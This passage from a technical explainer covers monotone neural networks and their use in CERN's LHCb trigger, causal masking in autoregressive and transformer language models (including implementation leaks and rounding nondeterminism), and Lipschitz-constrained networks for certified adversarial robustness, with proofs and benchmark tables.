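where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns that fall into a rise. With the ReLU, a weight of 2 contributes 2 · ReLU(x), which is flat and then rises, while a weight of −2 contributes −2 · ReLU(−x), which rises and then becomes flat. Training can thus choose between the two shapes by changing the sign of a weight.

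### Adding a slope

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, took another route. Suppose that every partial derivative of a network g, meaning its slope in one input with the others fixed, lies between −λ and λ. Add λ times the sum of the inputs:

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + … + xₙ).

Each partial derivative of f equals that of g plus λ, so it lies between 0 and 2λ, and f is monotone. This holds even where g is not differentiable, because raising an input by d lowers g by at most λd and raises the added term by exactly λd. If f should be monotone in only some inputs, the sum includes only those inputs. Kitouni and colleagues bound the slopes of g by rescaling the weights in each layer during training.

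The bound has to apply to each input separately. A more common bound limits the length of the gradient, the list of all the partial derivatives, to λ. This also makes f monotone but rules out too many functions. For f to be flat in two inputs at once, g must have the gradient (−λ, −λ), whose length is λ√2. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) therefore emphasizes bounding each partial derivative separately. It also replaces the ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs, because ReLU networks with limited weights have trouble reaching the steepest slopes allowed, which g must reach wherever f is flat. With a suitable way of limiting the weights, f can then approximate every monotone function whose partial derivatives do not exceed 2λ.

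Kitouni and colleagues warn about inputs that never vary independently. Suppose x₂ = −x₁ throughout the data. Both 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ are increasing in each input, but on these data the first equals 2x₁ and the second equals −2x₁. The guarantee covers changes in one input while the others stay fixed, and the data contain no such changes.

Sartor and colleagues compared these constructions on several standard data sets, including COMPAS, which contains records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and Auto MPG, which covers the fuel consumption of cars.

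| Construction | COMPAS, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Auto MPG, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 89% | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 75% | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 86% | 13.34 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 89% | 8.37 |
| Added slope (Nolte and colleagues) | 69.3% | 90% | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by sign (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 94% | 7.34 |

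Their own method has the best result in every column, but some of the gaps are small. On Auto MPG, the reported uncertainty is ±0.46 for their method and ±1.20 for the added slope, more than the difference between the two results. On COMPAS, the oldest construction in the table is only 0.2 points behind the newest.

### Selecting particle collisions at CERN

Kitouni and colleagues developed their construction for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Protons collide there 40 million times per second, which produces far more data than anyone can store. A system called the trigger immediately selects which collisions to keep, and the rest are lost. LHCb looks especially for particles that contain a beauty quark. These particles typically fly about a centimeter before they decay, and because they are heavy, their decay products tend to have a large momentum perpendicular to the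 beam.

In the simulated training data, however, extremely large displacements from the collision point came more often from background than from these particles, so an unconstrained network learned to reject the most displaced candidates. This maximizes the number of beauty particles kept, but the longest-lived ones are often the most interesting to physicists, and a new kind of particle might live longer still. Kitouni and colleagues made the network monotone in displacement and transverse momentum. In simulation, it kept nearly the same share of real decays at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), though the constraint lost a few percent of the decays overall. The network had only four inputs and three layers of 20 neurons, and it ran four times as fast as the decision trees it was to replace.

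Nolte and colleagues report that LHCb was using the method to collect data in 2022. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, describe two larger networks, one for pairs of particle tracks and one for triples. The network for pairs has nine inputs and is monotone in four of them. On a simulated decay absent from training, it kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, but the share it kept still dropped at very large displacements. At such distances the other five inputs, which the guarantee does not cover, can look much more like background.

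This gap has since become a practical problem. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) reports that each crossing of the proton beams at LHCb now produces 5.3 visible collisions on average, up from 1.1 in earlier years. The software sometimes combines tracks from different collisions into a single candidate, which seems to have lived for a very long time. Networks trained on such background learn to give lower scores to candidates with long lifetimes. The networks do not receive the lifetime as an input, only quantities that correlate with it, so their architecture cannot guarantee monotonicity in the lifetime.

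Albrecht and colleagues used a soft penalty on scores that depend on the lifetime. In one simulated decay without the penalty, the share of candidates that the network for pairs kept fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each picosecond of lifetime beyond 4 picoseconds. The better of two penalties reduced this decline to 1.1 points. For triples, the decline shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7, with an uncertainty of about 0.6, which is almost consistent with no decline. The monotone architecture stayed in place, although LHCb had applied some of its constraints only from 2022 to 2024.

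The collider shut down at the end of June 2026 for an upgrade that should take four years (Ware, *CERN shuts down Large Hadron Collider until 2030*, 2026), so the trigger currently has no new collisions to select.

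## Causal masking in sequence models, from 1999

A causal mask is a pattern of blocked connections that stops each position in a sequence from using later positions. It restricts which inputs can affect an output at all, whereas monotonicity restricts only the direction of the effect. Most large language models have a causal mask, and the reason for it comes from probability theory.

### From a joint probability to next-item predictions

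Suppose we want the probability of a whole sequence, say three binary digits x₁, x₂ and x₃. The product rule splits it into predictions of one item at a time:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of x₂ given x₁. The rule is exact for every distribution and works for any length. A network can therefore model whole sequences if it has one output per factor and each output reads only the items before the one it predicts.

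If an output could depend on the item it predicts, it could copy that item. The network could then assign every sequence a probability of 1, as Germain, Gregor and colleagues point out in *MADE* (2015). For the eight sequences of three binary digits, the total would be 8. With the restriction, the total is always 1. Only the last factor contains x₃, and its probabilities add up to 1, so summing over x₃ first removes that factor. This step would fail if an earlier factor also contained x₃. Summing over x₂ and then x₁ works the same way, so the network defines a valid probability distribution whatever its weights. Germain and colleagues call the restriction the autoregressive property, and models that have it are known as autoregressive.

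### Restricted connections before the transformer

Brendan Frey used this factorization in the 1990s with a single weighted sum and a sigmoid for each variable. In *Modeling High-Dimensional Discrete Data with Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (1999), Bengio and Bengio added a hidden layer and divided its neurons into groups, one per variable. Hidden group j takes input only from the variables before j, and output i takes input only from hidden groups 1 to i, so output i depends only on the variables before i.

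One of Bengio and Bengio's data sets described pieces of DNA by 180 binary features. A table of all combinations would have 2¹⁸⁰ entries, while the number of weights in the network grows only with the square of the number of features. After they removed the connections between weakly related features, the network predicted new cases better than every alternative on all four data sets. The unpruned network had the same guarantee, but on the DNA data it did worse than a model that treats the features as independent.

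In *The Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimator*, Larochelle and Murray (2011) used the factorization to replace the restricted Boltzmann machine. That popular model usually cannot compute the probability of an example, because the calculation sums over all possible configurations.

Germain and colleagues then showed how to restrict an ordinary network by multiplying each weight by a fixed 0 or 1. With D inputs, every hidden neuron is assigned a number m between 1 and D − 1. The neuron receives input d only if d ≤ m, and feeds output d′ only if m < d′. A path from input d to output d′ therefore requires d ≤ m < d′, so d must come before d′. In a deeper network, a hidden neuron receives values only from hidden neurons whose numbers do not exceed its own, so the numbers never decrease along a path and the same argument applies. One run of the network gives all the predictions.

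The order of the inputs is arbitrary. Germain and colleagues also trained a single network on many orders by reshuffling the numbers assigned to the inputs. Each order gives a valid distribution, but the distributions need not agree.

In 2016, Aäron van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind applied the idea to convolutions. PixelCNN generates an image pixel by pixel, row by row, and its filters set the weights for later pixels to zero. WaveNet does the same for sound. It computes the convolution y[t] = Σⱼ w[j] x[t − j] using only the weights with j ≥ 0, so y[t] uses no later sample. The first PixelCNN also unnecessarily prevented some earlier pixels from affecting a prediction. Its guarantee still held, because a causal mask only ensures that later inputs have no effect.

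### Attention and the mask

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network first looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token. In the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, positions then exchange information through attention. At each position t, three weight matrices turn the vector into a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The output at t is a weighted average of the values,

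yₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ, where aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ/√d).

The score qₜ·kₛ/√d determines how much position t draws on position s. The dot product qₜ·kₛ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and d is the number of entries in a key. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In matrix form, attention for all positions is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

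As written, every position draws on every other. The causal mask replaces each score that has s > t with minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later positions vanish from both the numerator and the denominator. With three tokens and some made-up scores:

| Position | Scores for tokens 1, 2, 3 | After the mask | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 2 | 1, −∞, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, ln 3, ln 4 | 0, ln 3, −∞ | 1/4, 3/4, 0 |
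| 3 | 0, ln 2, 0 | 0, ln 2, 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

The mask has to be applied before the softmax. Without it, the weights in the second row would be 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, and setting the last one to zero afterward would leave 1/8 and 3/8. A different third token with a score of ln 12 would leave 1/16 and 3/16, so the third token would still affect the second output through the softmax's denominator.

Position t may use token t itself, because its output predicts token t + 1.

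### The proof by induction

The claim is that after every layer, the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. This is true before the first layer because the vector at t comes from token t alone, perhaps combined with a signal for the position number.

Suppose the vector entering some layer at each position t depends only on tokens up to t. Then the query at t also depends only on those tokens, and the keys and values at each position s ≤ t depend only on tokens up to s. Positions after t have an attention weight of exactly zero, so the attention output at t depends only on tokens up to t. A transformer's other operations, such as small ReLU-type networks and normalization, work on each position separately, so they cannot bring in a later token. The claim therefore holds after this layer and, by induction, after every layer. The proof makes no assumption about the weight matrices.

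Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, state the result by comparing two runs. If two sequences agree up to position t, then the network's vectors at position t agree in every layer, a property they call prefix invariance. Computer security researchers have used the same form of statement since the 1980s under the name noninterference, which means that changing only the secret inputs changes nothing the public can observe. In a language model, the later tokens correspond to the secret inputs and the earlier outputs to the public observations. The guarantee concerns the flow of information, and stating it doesn't require saying what any token means.

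### Training on every position and reusing earlier work

A text of 1,000 tokens provides 999 next-token predictions to train on. The mask lets the network make them all in one pass, because no prediction can depend on the token being predicted. Without the mask, the network would have to process each prefix of the text separately.

The mask also saves computation during generation. A new token cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the program can store them. *BlockLock* (2026) describes the usual two phases. The program first processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores its keys and values. It then adds one token at a time, reusing the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. To generate 1,000 tokens from scratch, a program would process about 1,000 positions if it stored the keys and values, and 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 if it did not.

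Servers also share stored keys and values between requests that start with the same text. This particularly helps agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps and resend the whole transcript at each step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites an evaluation in which this sharing cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41 to 80%.

### Leaks that bypass the mask

The induction needs every operation to respect the order of the tokens. The attention mask only takes care of attention.

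Many large models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that assigns tokens to them. Usually each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, and these scores depend only on the token's own vector. Some experts may then receive far more tokens than others. To balance the load, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for that expert.

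Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring of three tokens. If their scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it takes the first two. If the third scored 0.9 instead, the expert would take the first and third, and the second token's vector would change because of a token that comes after it. According to *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026), the model learns in training to rely on information from future tokens, which it won't have when it generates text.

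*Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) has the same problem. Only the highest-scoring tokens in a sequence go through a given block of layers, and the rest skip it. The paper tests two remedies. One adds a term to the loss so that the router's output for a token is enough to tell whether the token would rank among the highest, but this worsens the language-modeling objective by about 0.2 to 0.3%. The other trains a small extra network to predict this without worsening the objective. Both make generation causal, but training still uses the real ranking, and the predictions can be wrong.

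Another remedy ranks tokens from different sequences against each other. This respects the order within each sequence, but one user's output can then depend on another user's text. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) raises this as a privacy concern and proposes comparing each token's score with a cutoff, maintained as a running average during training. With a cutoff of 0.35, the second token in the example passes whatever the third token is.

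Statistics computed across positions can also leak information from later entries. Suppose a layer subtracts the average of the whole sequence from each entry. The sequence (2, 4, 6) has an average of 4, so the first entry becomes −2. Changing the last entry to 12 raises the average to 6, and the first entry becomes −4. Global average pooling, which gave image classifiers their shift invariance, would leak in the same way if its result were used at earlier positions.

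These leaks are easy to miss because some knowledge of the next token makes it easier to predict, so the loss falls, and the problem appears only when the model has to generate text. Kim and colleagues test for leaks by running a model twice on sequences that differ only in the last token, and looking for the first layer in which an earlier position changes. They inserted 192 faults into eight public models, and their test found the right layer every time. Inspecting the masks caught none of the faults, which is unsurprising because the faults were in the layers' outputs and left the masks untouched. In a comparison on 96 of these faults, checking only the final outputs detected every one but couldn't locate them.

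The more important finding is a leak in two released models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B, in which later tokens affected earlier outputs once a text was long enough. Both models combine attention with recurrent layers, which process the sequence in chunks and pass a running summary from one chunk to the next. A programming error applied a mask to the wrong index when passing these summaries. Zamba2 had the same leak with random weights, and correcting the code reduced the effect to exactly zero in both models. The error is in the general-purpose version of the code, and Kim and colleagues could not test the faster version that a production server would probably use. Their first round of tests used sequences of 48 tokens, which were too short to reveal the problem.

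A program can also automate the reasoning in the proof. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) describes one that assembles new architectures from basic operations. It labels the intermediate values that contain future information, and certain operations, such as a masked softmax, remove the label. The program only builds architectures in which no future information leaks.

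### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced unstable answers from language models to this effect. Servers process several requests together for speed, and the order of additions depends on the number of requests and on how many tokens of a sequence the server processes at once. In 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", a model set to always choose the most probable token produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

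If only the content of a later token changes and the length stays the same, earlier values usually stay identical to the last bit, because the masked token contributes an exact zero and the additions happen in the same order. Kim and colleagues measured differences of exactly zero in eight models. In two others, changing a later token altered earlier values by about 0.00001. They attributed this difference to rounding because it did not grow when they made the change much larger. Changing the number of later tokens, or the other requests in the batch, can also change the rounding. The theorem is exact, but a program that implements it may match it only up to rounding error.

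When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small difference can change which one is chosen, and that changes everything after it. Reusing stored keys and values, which the proof permits, is a common source of such differences. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with and without this reuse on three models. The texts differed in every case with 16-bit numbers, but no tokens changed with 32-bit numbers. *Same Request, Different Answer* finds a lower rate of divergence when stored keys and values are shared between requests. One model's agent runs diverged in 37.4% of cases at 16 bits and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. On mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

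The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of the load. With this change, all 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt gave the same text, but in a speed test the server took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used server program, adopted the method. *Vosti* (2026) cautions that the rest of the server program must also behave consistently, since fixed arithmetic can still give different results if the inputs differ.

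### Position as a side effect

Without a mask or a position signal, attention treats a text as an unordered collection, so swapping two tokens only swaps their outputs. Designers therefore usually add position information. Haviv and colleagues (2022) left it out of transformers with a causal mask and found that the models predicted text almost as well, and that their internal vectors still contained the tokens' positions.

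The causal mask can provide position information. Suppose each text begins with a start marker whose value is 1, all other tokens have the value 0, and each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position. The output at position t is then the average of one 1 and t − 1 zeros, which is 1/t, and later layers can work out t from it. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can recover positions in this way. In their tests on problems longer than those in training, models without position signals did better than models with several common kinds of position signal. As with zero padding in image networks, an operation at the edge of the input gives the network information that nobody supplied explicitly.

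### What the mask does not control

The mask determines which tokens can affect an output, but not what that output is. After "The capital of France is", the mask's guarantee holds equally for a network that continues with "Paris", one that continues with "Lyon", and one with random weights. The proof would still hold if the whole vocabulary were relabelled. The mask also does not limit how strongly an earlier token can affect the output, since standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

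In a chatbot conversation, a company's instructions usually come first, followed by the user's message and then the reply. Causal masking guarantees that the user's message cannot change the keys and values the model computed for the instructions. But the reply comes after both and may depend on both, so the mask cannot prevent the model from following the user's message when it conflicts with the instructions.

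The restriction can also make it harder to answer a question that follows a long document, because the document's vectors cannot depend on the question. A network without the mask could use the question when computing those vectors.

Diffusion language models drop the causal mask. LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues presented in 2025, starts with a reply made entirely of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats the process. Each prediction can use text on both sides. However, the model can no longer compute the exact probability of a text by multiplying next-token probabilities, and its keys and values change as it fills in the blanks, so reusing them is only an approximation. Block diffusion (Arriola and colleagues, 2025) is a compromise that generates blocks of tokens in order, with a causal mask between the blocks but none within them. The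 start-up Inception has sold a diffusion model called Mercury since 2025. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues still described autoregressive language models as the dominant paradigm.

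## Lipschitz-bounded networks, from 2013

A causal mask determines which inputs can affect an output, but it does not limit the size of the effect, which can be very large in ordinary networks. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a trained classifier fail by adding a computed disturbance to its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. To a person, an adversarial example looks just like the original image, but the network misclassifies it.

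*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, including Biggio, 2026) reviews the decade that followed. Many early defenses worked against the known attacks until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakened them. The standard defense, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and teaches the network to resist them. This makes the network harder to fool, but it cannot rule out a better attack.

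Szegedy and colleagues also offered a partial explanation. They bounded how much each layer of the network could amplify a change in its input, and found the bounds were very large. A designer can instead build a network from layers that cannot amplify changes at all.

### The constant and how it composes

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

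where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the line y = wx + b, L is |w|. The ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. In a layer that computes Wx + b, the bias cancels when we subtract one output from another, so L is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm of W.

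If f has constant L and g has constant K, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ K ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ KL ‖x − x′‖,

so the constant of the combined function is at most KL. A chain of layers with constants of at most 1 therefore also has a constant of at most 1, however long it is. Most designs aim for this.

The product of the layers' constants can greatly overestimate the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. The two layers cancel out, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 · 2 = 4. For ten such pairs of layers, the product exceeds a million. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no known method remains practical as the networks grow. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that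 semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds, but the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

The usual way out is to choose matrices for which the product is not loose. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Rotations and reflections are orthogonal. Such a matrix preserves lengths, since

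‖Qv‖² = vᵀQᵀQv = vᵀv = ‖v‖².

A chain of orthogonal matrices has a constant of exactly 1, and the product of their constants is also 1.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives class y the highest score at an input x. Its margin M is the gap between this score and the second highest. If the input moves by δ, the scores change by a vector u, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. For a vector u of given length, the gap between y and a rival class shrinks most if y loses some amount s, the rival gains s and the other scores stay the same. The gap then shrinks by 2s. The length of u is √(s² + s²) = s√2, so the gap has shrunk by √2 times the length of u. No change in the input can therefore shrink the gap by more than √2 · L‖δ‖, and the predicted class cannot change as long as

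‖δ‖ < M / (L√2).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of M = 1, it is 0.71 if L = 1 and 0.071 if L = 10. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the decisions unchanged, and it would not increase the radius because both M and L would be multiplied by ten.

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but an input about 0.07 away lies on the boundary with another class. By the formula, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 · √2), or about 100. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

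The architecture guarantees the Lipschitz bound on the scores for all weights, but the certified radius also depends on the margin, and therefore on training. With random weights, a 1-Lipschitz network has valid certified radii, but they are probably too small to be useful. Training cannot give every input a large radius, because the margin is zero on the boundary between two classes. A prediction with a large radius is stable but may still be wrong.

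Training therefore has to enlarge the margins. One option is a loss that penalizes every example whose margin is below L√2 · ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants. GloRo (Leino et al., 2021) gives the classifier an extra class meaning "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus L√2 · ε, so it has the highest score exactly when the margin is too small to certify radius ε. Ordinary training for accuracy then also enlarges the margins.

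A Lipschitz certificate requires almost no computation beyond the run of the network that produces the scores. A complete verifier has to solve an NP-complete problem for each input of a ReLU network. Randomized smoothing, another alternative, runs any classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The certified radius grows with the size of the majority, but the guarantee is only probabilistic, and each prediction requires many runs.

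### Penalties and parameterizations

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a soft penalty. They add to the loss the term

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The term is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. To see how it acts, we need the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches vectors along its principal directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. Brau and colleagues show that, with suitable settings, one training step on the penalty alone turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

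But the rest of the loss also changes the weights, and only a few of these corrections are practical after each update. The matrices therefore end up close to orthogonal, with no strict bound. Small excesses multiply across layers, so a spectral norm of 1.05 in each of 50 layers allows a Lipschitz constant of 11.5 for the whole network.

Parameterization gives a strict bound. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula whose output always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The straight-line example used the same method to produce the positive slope e^a. After training, a program can usually compute Φ(θ) once and store it, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

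Spectral normalization (Miyato and colleagues, 2018) divides the weight matrix θ by its spectral norm. This is simple, but it scales all directions by the same factor. Singular values of 10 and 1 become 1 and 0.1, so the layer reduces changes in the second direction to a tenth of their size. The method also requires the spectral norm, which programs usually estimate.

AOL, short for almost-orthogonal layers (Prach and Lampert, 2022), needs no estimate. It computes θᵀθ, adds up the absolute values in each row, and divides each column of θ by the square root of the corresponding sum. For example:

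- If θ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then θᵀθ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).
- The row sums are 2 and 3, so the method divides the first column of θ by √2 and the second by √3.
- The resulting matrix has singular values of exactly 1 and about 0.41.

The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to networks in 2021, makes the matrix exactly orthogonal. It sets A = θ − θᵀ and computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that the transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for instance, it gives every rotation except the half turn. BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which describes a reflection.

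Other methods constrain a matrix and an activation together. Sandwich layers put the activation between two matrices that come from a single Cayley transform. SLL layers are residual, meaning that they add a correction to their input, and they scale this correction much as AOL does.

Convolutions are harder, because the matrix for a convolution on a whole image is huge. With circular padding, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and a designer can apply the Cayley transform or a similar formula to each one. The network then has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse in every such layer, even after training.

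### The matrix exponential, proved in full

Another parameterization that always gives an orthogonal matrix is

Φ(θ) = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Singla and Feizi used it for convolutions in 2021. The proof that the result is orthogonal takes three steps.

First, let A = θ − θᵀ. Transposing A gives θᵀ − θ, so Aᵀ = −A for any θ.

Next, let Q = exp(A). Transposing the series term by term replaces every A with Aᵀ, so Qᵀ = exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A).

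It remains to show that exp(−A) exp(A) = I. For any number t, the derivative of exp(−tA) exp(tA) with respect to t is exp(−tA)(−A + A) exp(tA), which is zero, so the product is constant. It equals I at t = 0, so it also equals I at t = 1, which gives QᵀQ = I.

Q is therefore orthogonal for every θ, so it preserves lengths and the layer Qx + b has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

In two dimensions, if θ has the rows (p, q) and (r, s), then A has the rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), with a = r − q, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a. The four adjustable numbers determine only this angle, so exp(A) can be any rotation but not a reflection.

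The proof uses the whole infinite series, so a program that stops early gives only an approximate result. In the two-dimensional case, I + A + A²/2 stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4), which is about 1.12 for a = 1 and exceeds 1 by only about a billionth for a = 0.01.

### Orthogonal matrices in the optimizer

This error is small at small angles, which makes a third approach practical. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the training procedure so that they stay orthogonal. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to a weight matrix W, which would break orthogonality. *LipNeXt* instead uses the gradient to compute a small matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ, and replaces W with W exp(Δ). By the proof above, exp(Δ) is orthogonal, so W exp(Δ) is too.

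Large networks learn in small steps, so Δ is small and the first three terms of the series are often enough. The procedure uses more terms for larger steps. The remaining errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the procedure replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

Such a layer computes Wx + b, which can have any Lipschitz constant if W is unrestricted. The bound holds by construction only if we count the restriction to orthogonal W as part of the architecture, and the training program has to enforce that restriction. If W is instead computed as exp(θ − θᵀ), it is orthogonal for every value of θ.

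The method works for matrices but not for convolution filters. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single plane with circular padding preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. An averaging filter with entries 1/2 and 1/2 does not preserve distances, because it turns the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into zeros. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in different directions, and mixes them back.

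Zero padding at first gave better results than circular padding, although it breaks the exact preservation of distances. Hu and colleagues suspected that the network was getting information about position from the zeros, as Kayhan and van Gemert had found in ordinary image networks. When they supplied the position explicitly, circular padding gave better results than zero padding.

### What ReLU loses

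Some architectures that enforce a Lipschitz bound cannot represent every function that satisfies it. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If each layer must be 1-Lipschitz, the first-layer weights (1, −1), which have length √2, must shrink to (1/√2, −1/√2), and the output weights (1, 1) must shrink to (1/√2, 1/√2). The network then computes |x|/2.

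Adding layers does not help, because the output can have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere only if every layer preserves the full change in x. A ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so it loses any change in that input. Every neuron that carries part of the change would therefore have to stay positive for all x, and the network could then compute only a straight line.

GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the loss by sorting the values within each group of neurons. Nolte and colleagues used the same idea in their monotonic networks. With groups of two, the first layer above produces (x/√2, −x/√2), and sorting turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of a small change. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.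 Combined with orthogonal matrices, this can do everything that sorting pairs can.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant. Their proof measures the size of an input change by its largest entry. The certificates above use Euclidean length instead, and Brau and colleagues caution that the proof does not carry over directly to that measure.

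Residual layers make ReLU usable again. A typical one computes

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. If x is a single number and W = w, the slope is 1 when the neuron is inactive and 1 − τw² when it is active. Since τw² lies between 0 and 2, the slope always lies between −1 and 1. With w = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that networks of such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. For functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier, the question is still open.

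### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually measure success by certified accuracy at a radius ε, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Common radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1.

These are small distances. A radius of 36/255 allows one color value of one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 steps. A change spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move each by only 0.65 of a step. An ImageNet image of the usual size has about 150,000 values, so even a radius of 1 allows each to move by only 0.66 of a step.

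Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks. The table shows the best earlier certified accuracy that they list in each case:

| Data set | Radius | Earlier network | Its ordinary and certified accuracy | LipNeXt's ordinary and certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2%, 78.3% | 92.7%, 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2%, 67.4% | 92.7%, 68.6% |
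| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2%, 54.5% | 92.7%, 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 52.3%, 40.7% | 57.0%, 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LiResNet (2023) | 18.8%, 14.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

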